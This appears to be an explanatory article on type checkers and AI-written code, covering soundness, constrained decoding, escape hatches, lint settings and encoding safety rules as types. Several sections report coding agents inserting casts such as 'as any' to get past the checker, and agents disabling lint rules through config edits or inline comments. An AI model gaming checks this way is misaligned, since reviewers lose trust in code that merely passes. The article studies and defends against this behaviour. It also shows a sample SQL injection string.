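# Using a type checker to guide and correct AI-written code

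## What type checkers guarantee, and the claim that they can guide a model

A type checker is a program that checks, without running another program, whether that program follows its language's rules about which kinds of value can go where. For example, it would allow adding two numbers but not adding a number to a list of names. TypeScript, Java, Scala, Rust and Haskell all have type checkers. Programmers have mostly used them on finished programs, which the checker either accepts or rejects with a list of errors.

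Since about 2022, researchers have also tried to use the same information both while a large language model (the kind of system behind AI coding assistants) is still writing the program and while the program runs. How much safety this adds depends on what a type checker can guarantee. That guarantee is exact but covers less than many programmers assume.

### Types and the typing judgement

A type is a label for the kind of value an expression has, which determines what a program may do with that value. An expression is any piece of code that stands for a value, such as `2 + 3` or the name of a variable. Here is a four-line function in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added. It is meant to check whether a piece of text represents a whole number.

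```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num, 10) === num;
}
```

The function completes a fragment from Mündler, He and colleagues' *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) and contains a mistake that the model CodeLlama 34B made. The first line declares that `text` is a string (a piece of text) and that the function returns a boolean (true or false). The second line converts the text to a number, `num`. The third line checks that the conversion worked, then calls `parseInt`, which reads a whole number from the start of a string, and compares the result with `num`. The type checker rejects the program at the `parseInt` call because `parseInt` expects a string and `num` is already a number.

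Type theorists write the checker's basic claim as a typing judgement:

Γ ⊢ e : T

This reads "in environment Γ, expression e has type T". The environment is the list of names that the code can use at that point, each with its type. On the third line of the example, it includes `text : string`, `num : number` and `parseInt : (string, number) → number`. The arrow separates what a function takes from what it returns.

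Brown University's *Safety and Soundness* divides a type system into a language of types, a set of rules, and an algorithm that enforces the rules. The rule for calling a function with two arguments is that if Γ ⊢ f : (A, B) → C, and Γ ⊢ a : A, and Γ ⊢ b : B, then Γ ⊢ f(a, b) : C. To give `parseInt(num, 10)` a type, the algorithm must establish that `num` is a string and `10` is a number. The environment Γ lists `num` as a number, and no rule turns a number into a string, so neither the call nor the function containing it has a type. Replacing `num` with `num.toString()` makes the program well-typed, because every part of the function then has a type that fits where it is used.

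The rejected version works when run, because JavaScript converts a number to a string when `parseInt` receives one. The repair therefore changes none of the function's answers. The accepted version has a bug. It returns true for `is_int("")`, because JavaScript converts the empty string to the number 0. The checker stopped a harmless slip and missed a real mistake because it only checks type labels against rules and has no access to what the programmer wanted. This is an extreme case, and the slips that checkers stop in ordinary work are often serious.

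### What soundness covers

Milner's *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978) is the classic statement of what those labels and rules achieve. Robin Milner was working on ML, a language for writing proofs by machine, and the bugs he had in mind came from LISP, which imposed no types. A LISP programmer who applied a list operation to something other than a list could add a table of properties to an integer, and could spend a long time finding out why. Milner's remedy dealt with types entirely at compile time, when the computer translates the program before running it. After nearly two years of use, he described ML's checker in passive terms, as a "valuable filter which traps a significant proportion of programming errors".

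As well as accepting or rejecting programs, ML's type checker inferred types, so programmers could leave most of them out. It treated each unknown type as a variable and each use of a name as an equation to solve. From only the body of a function that applies some operation to every element of a list, it would infer that the function takes an operation from α to β and a list of α, and returns a list of β, for any types α and β. Later attempts to guide a programmer or a model use similar by-products of checking, namely which type belongs at a given spot and which names could supply a value of that type.

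Milner's slogan was that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", and "wrong" had a technical meaning. He gave each expression in a small language a mathematical value, and set aside one value, *wrong*, for failures. An expression has that value in just two cases: when the condition of an if-then-else is neither true nor false, or when the program tries to call something that is not a function. The Semantic Soundness Theorem states that an expression well-typed with type T has a value of type T, provided the names it uses have values of the types that the environment lists for them. No type contains *wrong*, so the expression's value cannot be *wrong*.

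The same mathematics shows that this guarantee does not rule out programs that run forever. Milner's scheme gives such a computation the value "bottom", which belongs to every type, so an endless loop is well-typed wherever it appears. Milner also acknowledged that the system rejects some useful programs. One of his examples applies a single function to both halves of a pair. Using it to reverse two lists with different element types would be safe, but the rules require both halves to have the same type. He admitted that he did not know how burdensome such restrictions would be.

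Milner's proof was hard to extend to languages with features such as changeable memory. Earlier soundness proofs, according to Harvard University's *The Power of Syntax*, were brittle because each depended on a mathematical model made to fit particular features. Wright and Felleisen (1994) avoided such models in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*. They treated running a program as rewriting its text one step at a time, so that `2 + 3` becomes `5`, and proved that the rewriting preserves types. The structure of the proof stayed the same as they added references, exceptions and other features of Standard ML. Students now learn a later, simpler version made up of two theorems. Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, credit this version to Robert Harper.

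Preservation: if e has type T, and e takes a step and becomes e′, then e′ has type T.

Progress: if e has a type, then either e is a finished result or it can take a step.

A program is "stuck" if it is unfinished but has no next step. The expression `2 + true` is stuck because the language has no rule for carrying out that addition. Together, the two theorems imply that a well-typed program never gets stuck. Progress means that a well-typed program has a next step unless it is finished, and preservation means that it is still well-typed after that step, so progress applies again. The textbook chapter *Type Safety* works through the case of addition. If both operands have the type of numbers, either at least one of them can still take a step, or both are numerals and the rule for adding numerals applies.

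Type soundness is the theorem that a well-typed program never reaches a state for which the language defines no next step. Such a program can still do anything the language defines. It can return the wrong answer, or halt with an exception if the language has exceptions. It can also run forever, since an endless series of steps satisfies preservation and progress. It can even delete every file on the disk, because deleting a file is as well-defined an operation as adding two numbers. Ordinary types can't rule this out, however carefully they are used, and this is the most troubling limitation for anyone worried about what AI-written code might do.

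Timany and colleagues add two gaps that they think their own field has been slow to notice. One concerns escape hatches, which are features that turn off checking locally, such as `Obj.magic` in OCaml, `unsafePerformIO` in Haskell and `unsafe` blocks in Rust. Soundness in the progress-and-preservation form applies only to programs that are entirely well-typed, so the theorem doesn't cover a program that uses an escape hatch anywhere.

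The other gap concerns data abstraction, which is the ability of one part of a program to keep its internal data out of reach of the rest. Suppose a programmer defines a type for file names that have passed a safety check, and makes the checking function the only way to create one. This works only if no other code can forge such a value. Timany and colleagues point out that it is easy to define a language whose abstraction mechanism does not work at all and still prove progress and preservation for it. They propose returning to Milner's older style of proof, which is based on how a piece of code behaves from the outside, whatever it does internally, and using modern tools to make such proofs manageable. Researchers have used this approach for a machine-checked soundness proof of a significant part of Rust, including libraries that use `unsafe` code internally. Most languages in everyday use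 have no comparable proof.

### How a language model writes code

A language model produces text one token at a time rather than starting from typing rules. A token is a short piece of text, which may be a single character or a whole word. Mündler and colleagues describe the process as a loop. At each step, the model receives the user's prompt followed by the program text so far, and computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The loop repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end.

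Nothing in this loop checks the code against the rules of the language. The model has learned a lot about those rules from the code in its training data, but only as likelihoods. After `parseInt(num`, the continuation `, 10)` is probably very likely because programmers often write it there, but whether `num` is a string depends on an earlier line. CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`. When Mündler and colleagues used software to reject that continuation, the same model wrote `.toString()`, so the correct continuation had been available at a lower probability.

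Small risks also add up. Suppose each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a type error, independently of the others. A program of 500 tokens then has a probability of 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent, of being free of type errors. The per-token risk is much lower for the best models of 2026 than for the open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters that Mündler and colleagues tested. But however low the risk gets, the sampling loop alone can't guarantee that a program has no type errors.

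Most of the remaining errors are the kind a type checker is designed to find. In the TypeScript that Mündler and colleagues collected, an average of 94 per cent of compilation errors were type errors, and only 6 per cent were syntax errors such as a missing bracket. Their models had largely learned the language's grammar, and their mistakes were mostly inconsistencies between one part of a program and another.

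### Types as a guide before language models

Knowing that the next expression must be a string rules out most of what a programmer could write next. Synthesis tools used this fact well before language models could write usable code. A type checker takes a context Γ, an expression e and a type T and decides whether Γ ⊢ e : T holds, while a synthesis tool takes only Γ and T and searches for an e that makes it hold. Logicians call this the type inhabitation problem.

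*Complete Completion using Types and Weights* (Gvero, Kuncak and colleagues, 2013) turned the search into InSynth, a code-completion tool for Scala. The programmer declares a variable with a type and presses a key. InSynth reads T from the declaration and Γ from the position of the cursor, then lists expressions that would fit, with all their arguments filled in. In one example, the programmer wants an object that joins two input streams. InSynth searches more than 3,000 declarations and returns five suggestions, including the right expression, in less than a quarter of a second.

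The evaluation removed one expression from each of 50 pieces of working code and measured whether the tool could restore it. The tool placed the missing expression among its first ten suggestions in 48 cases, and first in 32. A version without weights, the scores that rank one well-typed expression above another, had the same type information but found the expected expression in only 4 cases, because far too many expressions fit. The weights combined a preference for declarations close to the cursor with counts of how often programmers had used each declaration in a body of existing code. The preference for nearby declarations accounted for most of the improvement. The counts improved the ranking in about a dozen cases and worsened it in four.

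Researchers now attempt something close to this division of labour with language models, using types to determine which code is admissible and statistics to choose among the admissible options. The statistical methods have improved far more than the typing methods have changed. Gvero and colleagues describe an older tool, Prospector, that looked for the shortest chain of method calls from one type to another. The 2025 system of Mündler and colleagues uses a very similar search to find that `.toString()` leads from a number to a string.

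Other researchers tried to generate whole functions from types. *Type-Directed Synthesis of Products* (2015) describes Peter-Michael Osera and Steve Zdancewic's approach, which rests on the Curry–Howard correspondence. Under this correspondence, a type is a logical proposition and a program of that type is a proof of it, so a theorem prover can also be used to write programs. But a proposition usually has many proofs. For example, functions that sort a list of numbers, reverse it, or ignore it and return an empty list can all have the same type. Osera and Zdancewic therefore asked the user for example inputs with their expected outputs, and used both the types and the examples to narrow the search.

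The alternative is to use a more precise type. Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama's Synquid (2016) uses refinement types, which are ordinary types with a logical condition attached, such as "a list of numbers in ascending order with the same elements as the input". Such a type rules out the do-nothing function and the reversing function, but someone has to write the condition. Polikarpova writes in *Generating Programs from Types* that simple types are friendlier to programmers but more ambiguous than expressive types. Anyone who wants to use types to constrain a language model faces the same trade-off, and must also decide whether the model or a person should write the condition.

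Programmers in dependently typed languages have used their checkers interactively for even longer. In these languages a type can refer to a value, so "a list of exactly *n* elements" is a type. Gvero and colleagues describe how the editor for Agda, one such language, lets a programmer leave typed holes in a program, which are marked gaps for which the checker can report the expected type and the names in scope. The programmer fills in a little, checks again, and sees what the remaining holes require, so the checker runs dozens of times before the program is finished.

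### Five things "active" can mean

*TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) claims that its method turns type systems "from passive compile-time enforcers into active agents of code safety". This oversimplifies the history, since Agda's checker and InSynth were already active. The claim about language models needs closer examination, because "active" could describe several quite different arrangements, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

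Sternfeld and colleagues prompted a model to write Scala code, then to list the code's weaknesses, and then to remove them using Scala's type system. They describe no step that returns the type checker's results to the model. Instead, the model is told to express safety rules as types. If it does this well, the ordinary compile-time check, which works just as it did in 1978, can enforce more than before. In the `is_int` example, the model might define a separate type for text that has already passed validation and make the function return a value of that type instead of true or false.

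Types can also serve as context. Assistants usually see the code around the cursor, but the relevant definitions may be in another file. *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that updates a `Model` in response to an `Action`, where both types are specific to one application. If the two definitions are in neither the prompt nor the training data, a model will generate plausible substitutes. The remedy is to have the checker find the type that the missing code must have, follow that type to its definition, and copy the definition into the prompt. For `is_int`, it would have been enough to include the fact that `parseInt` takes a string, though such a common fact was surely in the training data already. The benefit should be greatest for types that no training data could contain.

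A third arrangement, called constrained decoding, uses types to block tokens during generation. Software in the generation loop rejects any token after which no well-typed program is possible, so the model can't write `parseInt(num, 10)`. At every step, the software must determine whether some continuation would make the fragment well-typed, which raises the type inhabitation problem again. An ordinary checker can't do this because it checks whole programs and would reject every half-written line.

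Error feedback is much simpler to implement. The model writes a complete program, the type checker runs as usual, and any error message goes into the next prompt, for example that an argument has type `number` where the function requires a `string`. The model then tries again. Nearly any programming assistant can do this, since compilers already print error messages. Blinn and colleagues combine error feedback with type definitions in the prompt.

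The remaining possibility is to use types to limit what a program may do when it runs. Here the types track capabilities, which are values that code must have to perform a given action, such as opening a file or contacting a server. If nobody gives `is_int` a capability for the file system, and the language offers no way around the rule, then no version of `is_int` that passes the checker can delete a file. Ordinary soundness doesn't rule out such a deletion, because ordinary types describe only the data, whereas here the permission to act also has a type.

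These methods differ most in what they let a user conclude about the resulting program. Instructions and context shift the model's probabilities, usually for the better, but guarantee nothing by themselves. Blocking tokens can guarantee that any program the model finishes is well-typed, provided the blocking software is correct. Feedback gives the same guarantee only if the system refuses to deliver a program that still fails after the last attempt. Limiting capabilities lets the user draw conclusions about the program's effects, even when its answers are wrong. The methods can also be combined, which makes published results harder to interpret than they look. When a system with three of these features beats a system with none, any of the three could be responsible.

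One more complication blurs the line between passive and active. Take the plainest possible checker, one that only accepts or rejects and gives no reasons, and place it in a loop that discards each rejected program and asks the model for a fresh one. No type information reaches the model. The output changes all the same, because the user now receives a draw from the model's well-typed programs only. If W is the event that a program passes the checker and C the event that it does its job, the chance of receiving a correct program becomes

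P(C | W) = P(C and W) / P(W)

Suppose 80 of every 100 attempts pass the checker, and 48 of those 80 are also correct. A user who always takes the first attempt gets a well-typed, correct program 48 per cent of the time. Retrying until an attempt passes raises that to 60 per cent and takes 1.25 attempts on average. The checker only accepts or rejects code, but it still shapes the code the user ends up with because each rejection leads to another attempt.

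However, the loop selects for programs that the checker accepts, and it is easier to get a program accepted than to make it correct. In TypeScript, a programmer can write `parseInt(num as any, 10)`, where `as any` tells the checker to stop tracking the type of that one expression, so the error disappears and the program passes. A cast like this is one of the shortest ways for a model to get past the checker, and each retry gives it another chance to use one. How far an accepted program can be trusted therefore depends on which escape hatches the language provides and whether anyone has disabled them before the model starts to write.

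## Choosing a language and restricting its escape hatches

A team that wants a model to write its code must first choose a language, and often keeps the one it already uses. The choice matters because a passing type check lets the team conclude much more about the code in some languages than in others.

### What a passing check establishes

The expression `20 + "5"` adds a number to text, usually by mistake. In a dynamically typed language, such as JavaScript, Ruby or Python without annotations, nothing checks the types before the program runs. Python stops with an error when it reaches the line. JavaScript converts the 20 to text and continues with `"205"`. Either way, the mistake stays hidden until a test or a user runs that line.

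Gradually typed languages let programmers declare types in some parts of a program and omit them in others. TypeScript does this for JavaScript, and Python has optional annotations that separate tools such as mypy and Pyright check. A value of unknown type is labeled `any` in TypeScript and `Any` in Python, and the checker accepts it wherever another type is expected. A passing check therefore shows that the declared types agree with one another, provided that every value from an undeclared part has the type the rest of the program expects. Neither language tests that condition at run time, because TypeScript's compiler deletes the types before the program runs and Python itself does not enforce annotations.

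TypeScript can miss type errors even when a programmer has declared every type. Its type system is unsound by design, which makes it easier to combine with existing JavaScript. Duncan (2026) argues that AI turns this compromise "from a quirk into a liability". For example, if `xs` is a list of numbers, the checker normally gives `xs[0]` the type `number`, even though the list may be empty. The `noUncheckedIndexedAccess` setting closes this gap, but a team has to turn it on separately.

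In Java, Go, Rust, OCaml and Haskell, every expression has a type, and the compiler does not produce a program until the types fit. A passing check in these languages comes much closer to type soundness than one in TypeScript. Java and Go allow conversions from a general type to a more specific one that the compiler cannot confirm, but the running program generally checks the value during the conversion and stops if it has the wrong type. A TypeScript program would continue with the wrong value.

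### Where the 94 per cent figure comes from

People who argue for typed languages repeatedly cite the finding that 94 per cent of the compilation errors in model-written code were type errors. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025), by Cassidy Williams, reports this correctly. In the next sentence, though, Williams asks readers to picture their projects "if 94% of your failures went away". Williams is partly joking (the article also promises clearer skin), but compilation errors and failures are very different quantities.

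The number comes from Mündler and colleagues, who had six small open-weight models (2 to 34 billion parameters) write short TypeScript functions from two standard sets of exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, the models wrote 3,816 programs from scratch. About 1,620 failed the exercises' tests, including 292 that did not compile, 259 of them for reasons other than syntax. Type errors therefore account for about 16 per cent of the failures, and the same calculation gives about 25 per cent for MBPP. Most of the failing programs compiled but gave wrong answers or crashed.

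A share of errors also doesn't measure how often errors happen. In the Gemma 2 family, 103 of the smallest model's 636 programs did not compile, compared with 15 of the largest model's.

The figure also isn't evidence that typed code works better than untyped code. Plain JavaScript has no compile-time type errors because it has no type checker. Some of the rejected TypeScript programs, such as the `is_int` function with its harmless mistake, would have run correctly as JavaScript.

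### Stricter types or simpler ones

A better argument from Williams than the 94 per cent is that programmers now answer for a lot of code they did not write, and a type checker holds code from every source to the same rules. The amount of such code is growing quickly. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that AI agents started over 40 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. Agents have also weakened the old complaint that types are tedious to write. After more than 25 years of programming, Willison (2026) was coming round to type annotations because a coding agent could write them for him.

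Adoption figures are weaker evidence. TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub in August 2025, by GitHub's count, after growing about 66 per cent in a year. But Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025* put its lead over Python at roughly 42,000 contributors out of 2.63 million. Python grew almost 49 per cent over the same period, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*. Williams attributes part of TypeScript's rise to frameworks that use it by default, and calls the evidence for an AI effect correlative. Programmers may also prefer a language for reasons unrelated to how well models write it.

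Mark Seemann makes a more radical case for types in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?*, published on the ploeh blog in March 2026. Even if nobody is going to read the code, he would not trust a model's machine code or C on the internet, because both leave too many ways to misuse memory. Linters, which search code for suspicious patterns, raise false alarms that someone who understands the code has to judge, whereas a compiler rejects any program that does not type-check. Seemann would like a language for AI to have a more powerful type system than those in common use, including features people find inconvenient, though he does not expect this to make programs correct.

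*In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about powerful types. It describes agents that got their code running first and ran the type checker only at the end. They then found many type errors and used up much of their context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, on repeated attempts that made no progress. Checking after every edit used even more. The worst cases involved libraries with very elaborate TypeScript types, such as TanStack Router, where the agents guessed at what the types meant. In Python, the problem was that competing type checkers disagree about the rules. Go worked much better. Its types are simple, and a program with type errors does not compile.

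Seemann and Ronacher both value a compiler that refuses bad programs, but they disagree about how much a type should be able to express. The answer depends on how well models can use complicated types. Ronacher gave no figures and relied on his own trials with the agents of mid-2025, so models may have less trouble with such types now. Careful reasoning may help. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) found that prompting models to reason in a structured way improved results by 6.27 per cent in statically typed languages and 3.18 per cent in dynamic ones.

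Languages with very expressive types tend to have little public code for models to train on, and excellent types are not much help if a model has had little training in the language. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) reports that The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training models, after duplicates are removed, holds around 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. Mündler and colleagues cite an earlier test on difficult tasks in which 18 to 39 per cent of the Rust programs from three leading models of the time failed to compile. The rate was 40 to 60 per cent for OCaml and Haskell.

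It is uncertain how long this will hold. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) still thought it obvious that agents do much better in languages that were in their training data. But he no longer believed that the amount of existing code would lock in existing languages, and he expected more new ones.

### Comparisons with coding agents

In the most careful of the recent comparisons, Wu and colleagues gave five models 100 programming-contest problems in each of Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. The agents could see the tests and had up to 40 turns to pass them. Accuracy differed little between languages, except that one smaller model, Gemma, did much worse in OCaml. Token use differed more, with the models producing 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python on the same problem. Some of the extra tokens went to attempts that repeatedly failed to compile,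 and agents sometimes avoided the unfamiliar language by writing a draft in Python first.

The extra tokens could come from strict types or from the models' unfamiliarity with the language. Java is a useful comparison because it is statically typed and about as common as Python in The Stack v2. The models Qwen and GLM used 1.21 and 1.34 times as many tokens for Java as for Python, while the difference for Gemma was not statistically significant. Scarce training data therefore cannot explain all of the extra tokens. But Java differs from Python in many ways besides its types, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of typing either.

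Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, came closer in March 2026 by including versions of the same language with and without a type checker. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to build a miniature version of the version-control program Git and then extend it, 20 times in each language. (Endoh helps to develop Ruby and warns readers about that bias.) The averages for the whole task were:

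| Without a checker | With a checker | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python with mypy | 75 → 125 seconds | $0.38 → $0.57 |
| JavaScript | TypeScript | 81 → 133 seconds | $0.39 → $0.62 |
| Ruby | Ruby with Steep | 73 → 187 seconds | $0.36 → $0.84 |

Every run in this table passed its tests, so Endoh measured the overhead of type checking but could not have measured much benefit, since there were no test failures for it to prevent. He acknowledges that untested parts of the untyped programs may still contain type errors. The programs were also only a few hundred lines long, and types should help more in a large codebase, where no one can keep every definition in mind. Steep slowed the agent more than mypy did, and Endoh suspects this is partly because Steep is less common and so less familiar to the agent.

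Weak evidence from a larger codebase points the other way. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) followed one company's project as it moved from Anthropic's Opus to a model running on the company's own machines. With Opus, 41.7 per cent of the mainly TypeScript commits (saved sets of changes) were fixes (20 of 48), against 48.4 per cent for Python (46 of 95). That gap could easily be chance. With the local model, the shares rose to 63.3 per cent for TypeScript and 86.8 per cent for Python. The paper suggests that the TypeScript compiler caught some of the weaker model's errors before they reached a commit. This is plausible, but the two languages were probably used for different jobs, and some jobs need more fixing than others.

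*PlayCoder* (2026) tested programs with graphical interfaces and found that TypeScript did worse than JavaScript and Python. GPT-5-mini produced a program that ran for 30.9 per cent of the JavaScript tasks, 26.8 per cent of the Python tasks and 21.8 per cent of the TypeScript tasks. TypeScript could have come last because its tasks were harder, or because its compiler rejected programs that would have run.

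None of these comparisons separates the effect of typing from the model's familiarity with the language and its tools. A better experiment would run the same tasks in the same language with and without the checker, and score the programs with hidden tests that agents often fail. Meanwhile, a team whose codebase is in a language that models know well has little reason to switch to one with stricter types, and has more to gain from making its existing checks harder to avoid.

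### How a cast lets wrong code pass

A cast is an instruction to treat a value as having a different type. In this example an online shop adds a shipping charge to a price:

```typescript
function total(price: number, shipping: number): number {
  return price + shipping;
}

const shipping: string = "5";   // what someone typed into a form

total(20, shipping);            // rejected: a string is not a number
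total(20, shipping as any);     // accepted, returns "205"
total(20, Number(shipping));    // accepted, returns 25
```

The checker correctly rejects the first call. The other two calls both pass the checker, but only the last one fixes the bug. `Number(shipping)` converts the text to a number when the program runs. `shipping as any` leaves it as text, so JavaScript joins the 20 and the `"5"`, and the customer's bill comes to 205 instead of 25.

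The cast can also cause errors in other code. The function still declares that it returns a number, so the checker accepts any later code that treats `"205"` as a number. If that code calls `toFixed(2)` to show two decimal places, the program crashes, because text has no such operation. A programmer who investigates will start at the line that crashed, which contains no cast and looks correct.

TypeScript rejects `shipping as number` when `shipping` is text, because text and numbers have too little in common, but it accepts `shipping as unknown as number`. It also has the non-null assertion, an exclamation mark that makes the checker treat a value as present, and comments such as `@ts-ignore` that hide an error on the next line. Python has a `cast` function and the comment `# type: ignore`.

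Inside a Rust `unsafe` block, the ordinary type rules still apply, but the code may also do a few things the compiler cannot verify, such as reading memory through a raw pointer. A mistake there can corrupt the program's memory. Even tools that prove programs correct have escape hatches, such as the annotations that skip verification in Stainless, a verifier for Scala.

### How often agents use them

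*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compares how often coding agents and people use escape hatches in public TypeScript projects. The researchers used text patterns and then GPT-4o to select pull requests that changed types, which narrowed 33,596 from five coding agents to 545 and 5,080 from people to 269. The agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, compared with 0.24 times for the human ones. Agents also used more casts and non-null assertions.

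The ninefold figure is an average per pull request, so agents would score higher simply by making larger changes, and the two groups may have worked on different tasks. The agents also varied. Cursor added `any` about two and a half times as often as it removed it, whereas GitHub Copilot removed it more often than it added it. The data is from October 2025 or earlier, several model generations ago. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put getting code to compile ahead of keeping it type-safe, but we can't tell from counts alone why an agent wrote a cast.

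Human review is one possible safeguard, and reviewers were far more likely to turn down pull requests from agents than from people. Lee and colleagues report that projects accepted 45.8 per cent of the agents' pull requests and rejected 42.6 per cent. For human pull requests, the figures were 25.3 and 2.6 per cent. The paper's headline comparison of acceptance rates is misleading because most of the human pull requests had no decision. Among pull requests with a decision, the acceptance rate was about 52 per cent for agents and 91 per cent for people. The figures do not show whether escape hatches were the reason for this difference.

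Escape hatches can distort measurements too. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) compares tools that add type annotations to Python code, partly by counting the alarms that a type checker raises afterwards. An annotation consisting only of `Any` can suppress these alarms, so a tool could improve its score by writing `Any` instead of inferring a type. The paper therefore counts those annotations as well. A team that judges an agent by its number of type errors should also count the annotations that consist only of `Any`.

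### Settings that forbid them

The names of the usual settings promise more than they deliver. TypeScript's `strict` option stops the compiler from silently assuming `any` where it can't work out a type, but a programmer or model may still write `any` or a cast. In Python, `mypy --strict`, which Endoh used, also allows a hand-written `Any`. Forbidding the escape hatches themselves takes further settings, many of them in separate linters:

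| Language | Escape hatch | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | `any` written in the code | `no-explicit-any` (typescript-eslint) |
| TypeScript | `any` arriving from a library | `no-unsafe-assignment` and related rules (typescript-eslint) |
| TypeScript | casts | `consistent-type-assertions`, with the style set to `never` (typescript-eslint) |
| TypeScript | non-null assertions | `no-non-null-assertion` (typescript-eslint) |
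| TypeScript | `@ts-ignore` comments | `ban-ts-comment` (typescript-eslint) |
| Python | `Any` written in an annotation | `--disallow-any-explicit` (mypy) |
| Python | `# type: ignore` comments | `enableTypeIgnoreComments` set to false (Pyright) |
| Rust | `unsafe` | `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` (compiler) |

The Rust setting is the firmest, because nothing later in the same code can override `forbid`. It doesn't cover the libraries the code uses, many of which contain `unsafe` blocks. Scala's safe mode also builds such restrictions into the language.

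Seemann also recommends treating warnings as errors. When a value can take one of several forms, such as a payment by card or by bank transfer, many compilers only warn about code that doesn't handle one of them. Treating warnings as errors stops that code from compiling.

Some programs need to handle values of unknown type, such as data from another company's server. For these, TypeScript has a safer type than `any`, called `unknown`, which accepts any value but allows almost no operations until the code has checked what the value is. A ban on `any` is much easier to follow if the agent's instructions mention `unknown`.

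An agent that can edit every file can turn off lint rules by changing the configuration or adding an `eslint-disable` comment. ESLint, the program that runs the TypeScript rules above, ignores such comments when started with `--no-inline-config`. The configuration should be stored where the agent cannot edit it, and the check that decides whether code can be merged should run on a machine the agent does not control.

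## Writing safety rules as types

Strict settings enforce only the types that the code declares, and most code declares very little. The `total` function above accepts a shipping charge of minus 500, because minus 500 is a number. The checker can catch much more if the person or model writing the code writes the safety rules as types.

### From plain integers to a validated age

Sternfeld and colleagues, whose TypePilot method asks a model to write such types, use the example of a function that averages people's ages. With no special instructions, the model Qwen2.5-Coder wrote roughly this in Scala:

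```scala
def averageAge(numbers: List[Int]): Double =
  if (numbers.isEmpty) 0.0
  else numbers.sum.toDouble / numbers.size
```

The function takes a list of whole numbers (`Int`) and returns a number that may have decimals (`Double`). Given the ages 34 and −5, it returns 14.5. Given an empty list, it returns 0, which is also the average age of a group of newborns. The code lacks the rules that an age must lie in a sensible range and that an empty list has no average.

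A first step is a wrapper type, a new type that holds one value of an existing type. If `Age` wraps an `Int`, the checker no longer accepts a house number where an age belongs. But the wrapper alone doesn't check the number inside, so code could still wrap −5. A smart constructor prevents this. It is a function that validates its input before building a value of the type, and code has no other way to build one.

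The smart constructor must also report when it rejects an input. Scala programmers usually do this with an algebraic data type, which lists the forms a value can take and the data each form carries. `Option[Age]` has two forms: `Some`, which contains an age, and `None`. The checker rejects an `Option[Age]` where the code needs an `Age`, so the caller has to handle the case where there is no age. `Option[Double]` works the same way for an average that may not exist.

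```scala
final case class Age private (years: Int)

object Age {
  def from(n: Int): Option[Age] =
    if (n >= 0 && n <= 120) Some(new Age(n)) else None
}

def averageAge(ages: List[Age]): Option[Double] =
  if (ages.isEmpty) None
  else Some(ages.map(_.years).sum.toDouble / ages.size)
```

This is a tidied version of what Qwen wrote under TypePilot, with `private` added to the first line. That keyword stops code elsewhere from building an `Age` without calling `Age.from`.

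A refined type (also called a refinement type, as in Synquid) restricts the values of another type, as in "an `Int` from 0 to 120". Some Scala libraries offer such types and can check a constant like 34 when the program compiles. A number that someone enters in a web form still needs a check when the program runs.

### Compile time and run time

The new types catch two different mistakes at two different times:

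```scala
averageAge(List(34, -5))   // compile time: rejected, an Int is not an Age
Age.from(-5)               // run time: passes the checker, returns None
```

The checker would reject the first line even if both numbers were sensible, because the line passes on numbers that haven't been validated. It accepts the second line because −5 is an `Int`. The comparison with 0 happens only when the program runs. Real data couldn't be compared earlier, because it doesn't exist when the program compiles.

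Types make validation hard to forget, but they do not replace it. *Can types replace validation* (2022), an article on the ploeh blog, describes a `NaturalNumber` type that gathers the run-time checks in one place, so any code that receives such a number can rely on them. The essay *Parse, don't validate* gave this style its slogan. A validating function like `is_int` returns true or false, and the caller still has an ordinary string. A parsing function instead returns a value of a more precise type, which carries the result of the check.

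The caller can still mishandle a value that `Age.from` rejects. `numbers.flatMap(Age.from)` converts a list of numbers to ages but silently drops the invalid ones, so the average of 34 and −5 becomes 34. `Age.from(-5).get` crashes the program. Both pass the type checker, and a model that has just received an error about an `Option` could easily use either as a shortcut.

### Safe coding in large organisations

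A range check works for ages because the number itself shows whether it is in range. Other safety rules depend on where a value came from. In an injection attack, a program builds a command out of text and an attacker supplies text that changes what the command does. Suppose a shop looks up orders by inserting a customer's name into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

```text
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
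```

A customer who enters `x' OR 'a'='a` as a name gets everybody's orders, because `'a'='a'` is always true. The resulting query is valid SQL, and its text doesn't show which part came from the customer.

*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google prevents this with types. The function that runs a query accepts only a `TrustedSqlString`, and the functions that build a `TrustedSqlString` accept only constants in the program's own source code. The program passes the customer's name separately, through a placeholder in the query, and the database treats it only as data. In Go, the builder functions take a private string type that other modules cannot name. Go automatically converts a constant to this type but not an ordinary string variable, so passing a customer's text to a builder function fails the type check.

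The argument for safety is a short induction. Let P(q) mean that developers wrote every part of query q.

- P holds for every constant in the source code.
- If P holds for q₁ and q₂, it holds for the two joined together.

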